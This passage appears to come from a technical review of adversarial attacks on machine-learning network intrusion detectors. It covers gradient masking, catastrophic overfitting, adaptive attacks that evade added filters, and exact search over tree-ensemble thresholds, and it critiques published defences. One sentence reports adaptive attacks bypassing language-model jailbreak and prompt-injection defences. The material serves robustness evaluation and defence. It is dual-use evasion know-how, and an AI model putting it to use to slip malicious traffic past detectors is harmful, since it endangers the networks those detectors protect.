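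On other data the gradient attack is often the stronger of the two. In credit scoring, CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy to 2.6%, while MOEVA reduced it only to 24.1%. On phishing addresses the two were about equal against VIME, reducing accuracy to 56.3% and 56.5%, but together they reduced it to 49.5%. This is a milder version of the case with ten flows. Over all datasets and models, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where both MOEVA and a third attack, BF*, failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where the other two failed.

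The botnet results also depend on how long the search runs. MOEVA normally runs for 100 generations. With 200, detection fell below 40% for both RLN and VIME, and with 1,000 it fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG resisted the attack even at 1,000 generations. They may be robust, perhaps because they rely on features the attacker can't change, or the search may still have been too short.

With only 100 generations, the attack was too weak to measure the effect of a larger budget. RLN detected 94.0% of the botnet records at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 5, but its robust accuracy is zero at both budgets, because the longer search had already brought it to zero at ε = 0.5 and robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. In credit scoring, under the same suite, STG's accuracy even rose from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5, so the attack must have missed evasions at the larger budget.

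*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a public benchmark that applies the same suite to more than 200 models. It covers the four earlier datasets and a malware dataset, with the same five architectures, ordinary and adversarial training, and six ways of adding synthetic training data. On the botnet data, adversarial training raised VIME's detection under attack from 40.8% to 94.0% and RLN's from 94.1% to 97.1%, but it cut TabNet's detection to 0.2% even without an attack.

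The benchmark also compares attacks that follow the rules of the data with attacks that ignore them. For models with ordinary training, robustness to one kind was unrelated to robustness to the other. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that testing with an attack that ignores the rules can lead a developer to choose the wrong architecture or defence.

TabularBench keeps the standard setting of 100 generations for its main results. This makes it feasible to test 200 models, since the genetic search took roughly 100 to 160 seconds per model on the botnet data, while CAPGD took less than ten. But a search of that length had missed most of the evasions found by the 1,000-generation run. The RLN figures of 94.1% with ordinary training and 97.1% after adversarial training both come from 100-generation searches, so the three-point improvement is weak evidence that adversarial training helped.

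## Weak attacks that make a defence look strong

A defence can raise a detector's accuracy under attack either by removing errors within the allowed set of perturbations, which also raises robust accuracy, or by keeping the attack from finding errors that remain. Accuracy under attack doesn't show which of these happened, and many published defences turned out to have only hidden their errors.

### Gradient masking

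*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a situation where a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. Defences that rely on it exploit weaknesses in particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

Multiplying a detector's scores by 100 can make a gradient-based attack fail. The linear detector with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 gave a malicious flow a score of 0.35, and any budget above 0.1 was enough to evade it. Multiplying by 100 raises the score to 35. No decision changes, because the detector still flags a flow when its score is above zero. But the probability of "malicious" now rounds to exactly 1, so the slope of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, as in the earlier case of an overconfident detector.

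FGSM therefore leaves the flow unchanged, and the flow passes as robust in a test at ε = 0.12. Yet lowering the first and third features by 0.12 and raising the second by 0.12 still takes the score to −7, so the flow can evade detection. If every malicious flow in the test set were like this one, the share detected under FGSM would rise from 0% to 100% with no change in robust accuracy.

Attacks that don't need this slope still work. An attacker can lower the score directly, or compute the change on the unscaled detector and transfer it. SimBA also succeeds. It lowers the first feature by 0.12 and keeps the change because the score falls to 11 and the probability to 0.99998. Raising the second feature by 0.12 then takes the score to −1. ZOO fails because it compares the outputs for two nearby inputs, and both are exactly 1. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues,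 2019) recommends trying at least one attack that uses only the predicted label. Such attacks are slow, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident.

Rounding the inputs can also hide the slopes that a gradient-based attack follows. If a detector rounds each feature to one of 32 levels, its output is flat between levels, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) gets around this by applying the rounding when it computes the output and ignoring it when it computes the slopes. Random noise inside a model changes the slopes from one run to the next, so an attacker has to average them over many runs. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, reports that binarised networks mask gradients more strongly than full-precision networks, which sometimes makes them appear more robust when they are not.

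In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that claimed to withstand white-box attacks and had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks, including BPDA, defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with FGSM can produce masking unintentionally. Suppose the score of a malicious flow is $0.2 - 10u$ when the attacker raises one feature by $u$, and the budget is 0.1. FGSM sets $u$ to 0.1, where the score is −0.8 and the loss is large. Training could reduce this loss by flattening the slope, so that the score becomes $0.2 - u$ and never falls below 0.1 within the budget. It could also reduce the loss by changing the score to the curve used earlier, $0.2 - 10u + 100u^2$, which returns to 0.2 at $u = 0.1$.

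FGSM training uses only one altered point, and the bent version scores higher there, so this training favours it. But the flow still evades the bent version at $u = 0.05$. PGD can find that point, so PGD training would favour the flat version.

Mądry and colleagues observed this effect in 2017. They trained a large network on FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 8/255. It correctly labelled 90.3% of unaltered photographs, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The same network trained on PGD examples scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD. A comparison that used only FGSM would have put the FGSM-trained network 39 points ahead, even though it failed under PGD. The 95.1% is suspicious, since an attack shouldn't make photographs easier to classify. The network had learned to recognise traces that FGSM leaves in the image.

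Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named the effect catastrophic overfitting in 2020, found that it sets in abruptly during training and depends on the step size. With random starting points and the same budget of 8/255, one-step training with steps of 10/255 gave about 46% accuracy under PGD, while steps of 16/255 gave 0%. One-step training can therefore work, but an FGSM test doesn't reveal whether it has. The networks in these experiments take 3,072 numbers as input, while a flow detector takes a few dozen, so the effect may be rarer or milder on traffic, but a PGD test of the trained detector would show whether it had occurred.

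### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a list of checks that would have exposed past failures. The next table lists those that compare attack results with each other.

| What should happen | Reason | Usual cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't lower accuracy | A search that has converged gains nothing from more time | The attack stopped too early |
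| A larger budget doesn't raise accuracy | The larger box contains the smaller one | A faulty attack, often with an unsuitable step size |
| A very large budget defeats the model | The attacker can turn the flow into one of another class | Steps that are too short, or masking |
| PGD does at least as much damage as FGSM | PGD can take FGSM's step and then improve on it | A faulty PGD attack |
| Query and transfer attacks don't beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything that they do | Masking, or a badly tuned gradient attack |

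On photographs at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, depending on the dataset. Attacks on some models have needed a million. Any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000, so a low step count isn't a realistic limit.

When a very large budget fails to defeat a model, the researcher can usually find the reason in the altered flows. If the features stopped well inside the box because the steps were too short in total to reach its edge, longer steps will fix the attack. If the gradients are exactly zero, as in the scaled detector above, longer steps won't help, and the researcher needs another loss or a gradient-free attack.

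In intrusion detection, the large-budget check makes sense only if the attack may change every feature, even when the actual test restricts it to some of them. Zaro's attacks could change only 42 of 82 features, so a detector that relied on the other 40 could survive any budget even if the attack were strong.

A query attack that beats a white-box attack is the strongest sign of masking in the table. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the two flow by flow, then examining the flows on which only the query attack succeeded. In the botnet results of Simonetto and colleagues, the gradient attack fooled TabNet on no additional records, while the genetic search fooled it on all of them. Masking would produce this pattern, but the gradient attack may also have failed because of the 360 rules that valid records must satisfy. Zaro's query search also did more damage than white-box PGD, but the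 PGD attack ran for only ten steps, so its weakness is as likely an explanation as masking.

Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that a detector is robust, because the checks compare attacks with one another and all the attacks may miss the same errors. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass their whole list. They also note that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy every item. Random testing doesn't prove robustness either, because an attacker needs only one failure and random trials can miss rare ones. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

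### Four defended detectors

Alhadad and Nickray trained a transformer on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of simulated intrusions, in *A Transformer-Based Intrusion Detection Approach with Fast Gradient Sign Method Adversarial Training* (2025). Heydari and Nyarko proposed ADV_NN, a small neural network for UNSW-NB15 with two extra penalties in its training loss, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). Nasir, Javed and colleagues proposed LARAR in a 2026 paper with the same main title. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen built APELID+, which combines four tree-based models with a neural network, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection* (2025). The table shows how each team trained and tested its detector. The perturbation budgets aren't comparable across all rows, because LARAR and ADV_NN use z-scored features and the other two use min-max scaling.

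| Detector | Attack in training | Attacks in testing | Reported accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-trained transformer | FGSM, ε = 0.015 | FGSM, apparently at the same ε | 99.46% or 99.56% |
| ADV_NN | PGD, ε rising to 0.2 | FGSM, PGD and transfer, ε up to 0.15 | Over 80% |
| APELID+ | ZOO and HopSkipJump, for the trees only | The same two, plus five gradient attacks on the neural network; no ε given | 98.73% |
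| LARAR | PGD, ε rising to 0.3 | FGSM, PGD and transfer, ε = 0.3 | 31.5% (FGSM), 33.2% (PGD) |

For their transformer, Alhadad and Nickray list an ε of 0.02 but clip every change to 0.015, so the budget is 0.015 on features that run from 0 to 1. At this budget, the transformer scored 96.81% under FGSM even without adversarial training, so adversarial training could add little more than three points. Since FGSM is the only attack in both training and testing, the result could reflect either robustness or catastrophic overfitting.

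The two reported scores also seem to come from different data. The 99.56% in the body of the paper matches 11 errors among the 2,519 test flows. The 99.46% in the abstract doesn't match any whole number of errors among 2,519, but it does match 54 among 10,077. The 96.81% and all the training accuracies in the paper also match whole numbers of errors among 10,077, so the abstract probably gives accuracy on attacked training flows. The test shows only that robust accuracy on the test flows is at most 99.56% at ε = 0.015, and it could be much lower.

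Under PGD, ADV_NN's accuracy was 83.70% at both ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15, with identical precision and recall. Heydari and Nyarko used ten steps of 0.01 from the original flow, so PGD could not move any feature by more than 0.10. Any detector would show this plateau under such an attack, so it is not evidence of masking. FGSM can move features by the full 0.15, and at that budget it reduced accuracy to 80.49%. The claim of "over 80%" therefore holds by half a point, but 80.49% is only an upper bound on accuracy at that budget because it comes from a one-step attack.

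The reported accuracy of more than 85% under transfer attacks at ε = 0.15 may be for a perturbation of only 0.075, because the list of settings halves the perturbation for these attacks. The two extra penalties, the main novelty of ADV_NN, raised accuracy under the short PGD attack only from 82.25% to 84.07% in the best combination. Heydari and Nyarko acknowledge that they did not test adaptive or gradient-free attacks.

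The FGSM result remains the tighter bound for LARAR, at 31.5%, but the training method also has a flaw. The penalty for each hidden layer is a learned weight times the relative shift that the attack causes in that layer's output, so training can always reduce the loss by lowering the weights. By the last epoch both weights were about −19, and the penalty had become a reward for large shifts. Nasir and colleagues interpret the negative weights as stronger regularisation. The shifts still shrank during training, presumably because another part of the loss penalises changes in the last hidden layer.

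Nguyen and colleagues give no ε or step count, so the 98.73% they report for APELID+ isn't a bound on robust accuracy at any known budget. Five of their seven attacks target the neural network, which has only a tenth of the ensemble's vote, so they barely affect the outcome. The undefended version, APELID, scored 99.70% under all five, the same as with no attack. The abstract reports a fall from 99.7% to 1.14% under FGSM, but the 1.14% is the neural network's score on its own.

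HopSkipJump did the most damage to APELID, reducing its accuracy to 52.75%. Nguyen and colleagues then built APELID+ by retraining the trees on examples from HopSkipJump and ZOO, and accuracy under HopSkipJump rose to 99.92%. That is surprisingly high, because HopSkipJump should succeed against almost any detector when it has no distance limit. Perhaps the altered flows were generated by attacking the original models, since the published algorithm for the defence has no step that attacks the retrained models. In that case, the 99.92% measures resistance to a transfer attack.

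The neural network also has a filter that reduces each input to 5 bits. With the filter, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 1.14% to 97.69%, exactly the same as its accuracy with no attack. The rounding may have undone the attack's changes, or it may have left FGSM with no gradient to follow. An attack with BPDA would help show which happened, but the paper doesn't describe one. The strength of the PGD attack was already in doubt before the defence was added, because PGD left the network with 43.47% accuracy while FGSM left it with 1.14%.

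It is also unclear why accuracy in the combined test was 98.73%. Under each of the seven attacks separately, APELID+ misclassified at most 0.08% of flows, and these shares add up to 0.29%. Even if a flow counted as misclassified whenever any attack succeeded, accuracy would be at least 99.71%, so the combined test must have used other altered flows. One of the published algorithms gives each of the five models its own altered version of a flow and then combines their votes, but a real attacker can send only one version.

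In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) evaluated about 2,200 configurations of neural detectors. They conclude that shallow networks with few features and ReLU units are inherently robust, and that such a network outperforms deeper ones with adversarial training. They treat gradient attacks as a theoretical worst case, but they use only FGSM, PGD and BIM, which is PGD without a random start. Carlini and colleagues call BIM and PGD nearly identical and see little value in running both. The attacks succeeded less often on ReLU networks than on networks with two smoother activation functions, tanh and ELU. This could mean that ReLU networks have fewer misclassified inputs within the perturbation budget, or that their gradients lead to those inputs less reliably. Testing all three kinds of network with a query attack, which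 uses only the model's outputs, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Carlini and colleagues consider it the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, because existing attacks and their default settings were developed against older defences. Like cryptographers, they assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret, such as a random number drawn for each input, if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it.

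They see no justification for testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) adds two modules that look for traces of an attack called PANDA, and assumes that the attacker doesn't know about them. This test can show whether the modules catch PANDA in its present form, but not how well they work against an attacker who knows about them.

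Suppose the original linear detector is combined with a filter that discards any flow whose first feature is more than 0.1 below its normal level. The malicious flow has a score of 0.35, its first feature starts at the normal level, and the budget is 0.15. FGSM moves all three features by the full 0.15, which lowers the score to −0.175, but the filter discards the flow because its first feature is now too low. An attacker who knows about the filter lowers the first feature by only 0.1 and moves the other two by 0.15. The score falls to −0.075, and the flow passes both the detector and the filter.

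In general, let $z(x')$ be the detector's score and $h(x')$ the filter's suspicion, with rejection above a threshold τ. The attacker can combine both conditions in one objective:

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \max\{\, z(x'),\; c\,(h(x') - \tau) \,\}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant that balances the two terms. The flow gets through if the result is zero or less. Running PGD on $z$ alone often pushes the flow further than necessary, which makes it easier for the filter to catch.

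The same objective applies to a detector that can decline to classify a flow, if it blocks the flows it rejects or raises an alarm. If it lets them through, the attacker benefits from rejection, and $h$ should be high instead. Either way, the paper has to report how much benign traffic the detector rejects.

A more basic problem is that a deployed detector can't apply LARAR's early-warning filter as written. The filter flags a flow when the shift in a hidden layer exceeds a threshold, but calculating that shift requires both the unaltered and the altered flow, and a deployed detector receives only one of them.

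Some defences choose a model at random for each flow. Apollon, which Nguyen and colleagues compare with APELID+, uses a related method. It selects a classifier for each input with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which option tends to work best. Suppose a detector picks one of three models with equal probability. A flow altered against one model may fool only that model, and so evade detection a third of the time. An adaptive attack minimises the average score over all three and may find a flow that fools them all. Even without such a flow, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, though the failures may raise alarms. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice as a check. If the attack still fails against a single known model, the attack probably needs repair.

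An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and circumvented all of them. They worked out why each defence might stop existing attacks, then built a separate attack for it, often a simple one.

The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 that adaptive attacks had bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions, with success rates above 90% for most of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued earlier that year that such problems are becoming harder to evaluate, because researchers can no longer define a successful attack precisely or search for one efficiently. Neither difficulty arises in testing flow detectors when the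 test alters feature values directly. The perturbation limits are explicit, a wrong label counts as success, and running thousands of attack steps on a small network takes little compute.

Independent re-evaluation would help, but Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Among the four detectors above, the closest to a re-evaluation is the version of ADV_NN that Nasir and colleagues trained as a baseline for LARAR. It scored 27.0% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, whereas Heydari and Nyarko had reported 80.49% at ε = 0.15. This is useful evidence about larger budgets, but Nasir and colleagues used the same kinds of attack as before, so ADV_NN still hasn't been tested with an attack designed against it.

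## Tree ensembles: why studies reach opposite verdicts

Many intrusion detectors use decision trees instead of neural networks, and published results differ on how well they withstand attack. Raj and colleagues trained a random forest, a detector made of many trees, that labelled 99.98% of unaltered flows correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.8% under attack at ε = 0.01, and they advise against using it in all seven of their deployment scenarios. Zaro's random forest still flagged 99.8% of malicious flows at ε = 0.5, and Zaro considers tree ensembles safer than small neural networks on that data.

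### How a tree ensemble decides

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a flow. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, such as whether the flow lasted less than two seconds, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data, chooses each test from a random subset of the features, and averages the trees' outputs (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*). Gradient boosting, for which XGBoost is a widely used program, trains the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

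A tree's output stays constant while a feature moves between two thresholds, then jumps when the feature crosses one. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD would leave every flow unchanged and accuracy would not drop. A tester has to transfer altered flows from another model, query the ensemble, or work directly with its thresholds.

### The collapse at ε = 0.01

Raj and colleagues chose transfer. They ran FGSM and PGD on their CNN and gave the altered flows to the forest, with these results.

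| Attack, computed on the CNN | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.8% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 26.9% | 26.6% | 28.0% |

The scores barely depend on the attack or the budget, and they are all close to the share of benign traffic in the test set:

$$\frac{66{,}299}{246{,}283} = 26.9\%$$

A program that called every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9%. Its F1 score would also be close to the forest's. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a class's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of its flows that the model finds). The program's benign precision would be 0.269 and its benign recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.424. Its F1 for every other class would be zero, so its average weighted by class size would be 0.269 × 0.424 = 0.114. The forest's weighted F1 was between 0.112 and 0.118 in five of the six tests, and 0.139 under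 PGD at ε = 0.1.

The attacked forest therefore probably labels nearly everything benign. If so, it catches almost no attacks, which is worse than a reader would expect from its 26.8% accuracy. But this doesn't fit with Raj and colleagues' statement that under FGSM at ε = 0.01 benign classification "essentially failed completely", and that only the brute-force category kept an F1 above 0.4. A forest that labelled everything benign would have a benign F1 of 0.42 and a brute-force F1 of zero. A table of true against predicted classes would show which account is right.

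Under PGD, the forest's accuracy rises from 26.6% to 28.0%, or by about 3,400 flows, when the budget doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so the forest's robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is at most 26.6%. A transferred attack can easily produce such a rise in measured accuracy, because PGD optimized the perturbations against the CNN and didn't use the forest's thresholds.

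### Was the direction of the change to blame?

At ε = 0.01, the CNN still labelled 95.5% of the FGSM flows correctly, but the forest's accuracy on the same flows fell to 26.8%. Transferred examples usually do less damage to the new model than to the one they were computed on, so the direction of these changes probably didn't matter much. The forest may be sensitive to any change of this size.

A control with random signs at the same ε, like the one Zaro ran, can test this. If the forest's accuracy also fell to about 27%, the adversarial direction would have added nothing, and ordinary measurement differences between two networks might make the detector fail too. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the CNN's gradients would have caused the drop.

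Raj and colleagues tested Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 but report no figures. They rate the forest as unsuitable for deployment when traffic shifts. That judgement covers both the noise test and one with altered class proportions, so noise may have hurt the forest. Gaussian noise is not quite an equal-budget control, because with a standard deviation of 0.01, about a third of the features move by more than 0.01. Under Zaro's random-sign perturbations at ε = 0.5, the forest still detected 100.0% of malicious flows and XGBoost detected 99.9%.

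An even simpler control is to run the whole attack procedure with ε = 0. The forest should then score 99.98% again. A lower score would indicate a software fault, such as training the forest on raw data but testing it on rescaled data. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but such a fault would produce the same pattern of immediate collapse, one predicted class and almost no dependence on ε.

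### Searching the thresholds

Zaro attacked two tree ensembles directly, a forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300. Under SimBA, the query attack, detection was 99.8% for the forest and 99.3% for XGBoost at ε = 0.5. Running SimBA for five passes instead of two, on a smaller sample, gave 99.7% and 99.2%, so more queries of this kind would probably not have helped the attack much.

But SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it can miss an evasion between them. Suppose a detector calls a flow benign only if one feature is between 0.03 and 0.06 above its current value. With ε = 0.1, SimBA tries +0.1 and −0.1, and the detector flags both. Zaro therefore added a tree-aware search. For each feature the attacker controls, it reads the ensemble's thresholds within the permitted range, tries a value just below and just above each one, and keeps the value with the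 lowest score. It tries up to 24 thresholds per feature, chosen at random if there are more, and goes through the features three times. In the example, it finds the evasion when it tries a value just above the threshold at +0.03.

This search still changes one feature at a time. For example, a single tree might call a flow benign only if it has fewer than 10 packets and lasts less than 2 seconds. A malicious flow with 12 packets and a duration of 2.5 seconds fails both conditions. Lowering the packet count to 8 or shortening the flow to 1.5 seconds doesn't change the tree's output, because the other condition still fails. Making both changes evades detection, but a search that accepts a change only when the score falls never makes the first one. A forest of 100 trees is less likely to block the search this way, since some other tree may respond to one change alone.

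*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) searches over leaves instead of feature values. Each flow reaches one leaf in each tree, and these leaves determine the ensemble's output. The attack repeatedly replaces the current combination of leaves with the best valid one that differs in a single tree. Moving to a different leaf can involve changing several features, so this search could make both changes in the example in one move.

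### Exact search

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) showed how to find the exact smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it. All values of a feature between two neighbouring thresholds give the same output, so there are only finitely many cases to consider. They wrote these cases as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programs.

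The two-question tree above is small enough to write out. Let $p_1 = 1$ if the flow has fewer than 10 packets and $p_2 = 1$ if it lasts less than 2 seconds, and let both be 0 otherwise. The tree has three leaves:

- $l_1$, for 10 packets or more (malicious, score +1)
- $l_2$, for fewer packets but 2 seconds or more (malicious, score +1)
- $l_3$, for fewer packets and less than 2 seconds (benign, score −1)

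The variable of the leaf that the flow reaches is 1, and the others are 0. The tree's structure then becomes

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 = 1, \qquad l_2 + l_3 = p_1, \qquad l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_2$$

and evasion requires a negative score:

$$l_1 + l_2 - l_3 < 0$$

The solver finds $p_1 = p_2 = l_3 = 1$, the evasion that changes both features. If the budget doesn't allow the flow to become shorter than 2.1 seconds, $p_2$ is fixed at 0, which forces $l_3$ to 0. Then $l_1 + l_2 = 1$, the score is +1, and the program has no solution. This proves that no altered flow within the budget can evade the tree.

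For an ensemble, the program adds up the scores of all the trees and includes constraints that keep the results of their tests consistent. If one tree tests for fewer than 10 packets and another for fewer than 15, any input that passes the first test must also pass the second. The program can also include rules about the data, such as a requirement that exactly one of several categories applies.

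Exact search can be slow. Kantchelian and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the values satisfy the clause, and otherwise minus the number of clauses. The total is positive only if the values satisfy every clause, so a method that could search every ensemble quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly. Real ensembles are often easier, but Chen and colleagues note that one example can take up to an hour. Exact searches therefore have three possible outcomes, which *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) lists as an adversarial example, a proof that none exists, and a timeout.

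### Upper and lower bounds for two detectors

Zaro ran this kind of exact search on both tree ensembles, with up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five training runs. The search kept whole-number features as whole numbers and kept minimum values below means and maxima. Across the five runs, it found 55 evasions that worked on the real model and left 49 flows undecided.

Counting the undecided flows as missed gives a lower bound on worst-case detection, and counting them as detected gives an upper bound. The table compares these bounds with the results of the tree-aware search.

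| Detector | ε | Tree-aware search | Exact search, lower bound | Exact search, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 99.3% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

For the forest at ε = 0.5, worst-case detection on the sampled flows is between 98.8% and 99.3%. No attack inside the same box, including any invented later, can reduce detection on these flows below 98.8%. An attack alone would have given only the upper bound.

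In three rows, however, the tree-aware search brought detection below the lower bound of the exact search, by about 0.3 points for XGBoost at ε = 0.2. This couldn't happen if both searches used the same flows and stayed in the same box. The exact search may have skipped flows that the detectors already missed before any attack, or the tree-aware search may have left the box slightly, because it rounds whole-number features and re-orders minima, means and maxima after changing them. The differences are too small to affect the verdict on these detectors, but they show that the two columns don't measure exactly the same thing.

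### Six differences between the studies

The table lists the main differences between the two tests of random forests.

| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ACI-IoT-2023 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017, without duplicates |
| Features | 30, including flow identifier, ports and timestamp | 82, without identifiers, addresses, ports or timestamp |
| Features the attacker may change | All 30 | 42 |
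| Unit of ε | Standard deviation | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
| Attacks | FGSM and PGD transferred from the CNN | Transferred FGSM and PGD, SimBA, tree-aware search, exact search |
| Score | Accuracy over twelve classes | Share of malicious flows flagged at a 1% false-positive rate |

Attack strength can't explain the gap between the studies' results, because the forest that was more robust was tested against the stronger attacks. Zaro also transferred FGSM and PGD from a neural network, as Raj and colleagues did, and the forest detected 100.0% of malicious flows at every perturbation budget.

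The result holds on more than one dataset. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Zaro's forest kept a detection rate of at least 99.8%, and XGBoost at least 99.1%, under the gradient and query attacks at budgets up to 0.2. The data may still matter, because neither dataset comes from Internet-of-Things devices.

For short flows, the smallest budget in one study can permit a larger change than the largest budget in the other. With the flow durations in the earlier example, ε = 0.01 on z-scores allows a change of 0.3 seconds, so a 50-millisecond flow can last up to 350 milliseconds. On the log scale, ε = 0.5 allows a factor of 5.2, so the same flow can last up to 260 milliseconds. If many flows are short, a tree may have several thresholds within these ranges.

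The identifying features are a likely cause of the collapse. The features that Raj and colleagues list add up to 30 only if the flow identifier, both ports and the timestamp are included, so the forest received these fields as inputs. Researchers record simulated attacks at particular times, and a tree can learn that schedule. If the recording ran evenly over five days, the timestamp would have a standard deviation of about 35 hours, and ε = 0.01 would move a flow by 21 minutes. That could move it from a short attack into a period of benign traffic. If port numbers were spread evenly over their range, the same ε would move a port by 189, for example from 80 to 269. Flow identifiers usually contain both machines' addresses, and after conversion to whole numbers, a small shift turns one connection's identifier into another's.

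The other forest may have resisted the attack because of the features that the attacker was not allowed to change. Zaro excluded server responses, connection flags and protocol fields from perturbation, and suggests that many splits in the trees use them. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The alarm threshold also makes Zaro's forest harder to evade. Suppose only 1% of benign flows receive more than 5 attack votes from 100 trees. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate then raises an alarm at 6 votes, so an attacker has to get at least 95 trees to vote "benign". The forest of Raj and colleagues labels a flow benign if "benign" has more votes than each attack class. An attack that gets 80 of 100 trees to vote "benign" would therefore evade this forest but not Zaro's.

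Raj and colleagues attribute the trees' collapse to their one-feature splits, which they say produce brittle boundaries that attackers easily exploit. Zaro's trees also split on one feature at a time and withstand an exact search, so such splits alone can't cause a collapse. They may still cause one when the attacker can reach thresholds on features such as the timestamp.

### An experiment that would decide it

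The zero-budget and random-sign controls should come first, since a failure of either would change the question. If the forest of Raj and colleagues passes both, the next step is to repeat the transferred attack on the same trained forest, with the flow identifier, ports and timestamp held fixed and everything else unchanged. Any recovery in accuracy must then come from protecting those fields. If accuracy returned to 99%, the changes to those fields would explain the collapse. If it stayed at 27%, the cause would lie in the traffic statistics or their scale.

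Freezing the identifying fields shows why this forest failed. Retraining the forest without them would not, because the trees would then split on other fields. It would instead show how robust a forest can be on this data.

The reverse experiment would test Zaro's explanation by running an exact search on the same forest with all 82 features open to the attacker and the data, scale, budget and alarm threshold unchanged. A large drop in detection would show that protecting 40 features accounts for the robustness. If detection stayed near 99%, that protection would not be the explanation, and the low alarm threshold or wide gaps between benign and malicious traffic would become more likely. The search needs to be exact because a weaker attack could fail for reasons unrelated to the forest.

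### Evidence from other tests

The oldest exact results support the view that trees are fragile. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured the smallest successful change on 100 images. Boosted trees and a random forest were the easiest to evade under all four norms they used. The distances were exact for the trees but only approximate for a neural network, which could make the network look more robust than it is. But linear models and a model built from several linear classifiers, whose distances were also exact, were harder to evade than the trees. The attacker could change all 784 pixels, just as the attacker in the test by Raj and colleagues could change every feature.

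Tree ensembles can also differ greatly in robustness depending on their training. An ordinary tree chooses the threshold that best separates the training data, even if many examples lie just beside it. Chen and colleagues changed the rule so that examples within an attacker's reach of a threshold count as falling on whichever side is worse for the model. On four datasets, this increased the average smallest perturbation needed for evasion, measured in the maximum norm, by a factor of 2.78 for boosted trees and 3.52 for random forests. The models still split on one feature at a time, but with better-placed thresholds.

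How much hardening helps can depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened boosted trees by training them on more than 11 million images with up to 28 changed pixels. The hardened trees were the most robust of all their models when the perturbation was measured by the number of changed pixels, but they were easier to evade than the original trees under the other three norms.

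Comparisons within intrusion detection are weaker evidence. *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (Heydari and Nyarko, 2025) tested a random forest and a neural network on UNSW-NB15 with 150 steps of PGD. When each feature could move by 1% of its range, the forest's accuracy fell from 87% to 70% and the network's from 79% to 50%. At 5%, the forest scored 49% and the network 48%. The forest appears more robust at the smaller budget, but Heydari and Nyarko don't say which model supplied the gradients for the attack on it. If they came from the network, the attack was white-box for the network but transferred for the forest, which could explain the forest's 20-point lead. They also report no random-noise control.

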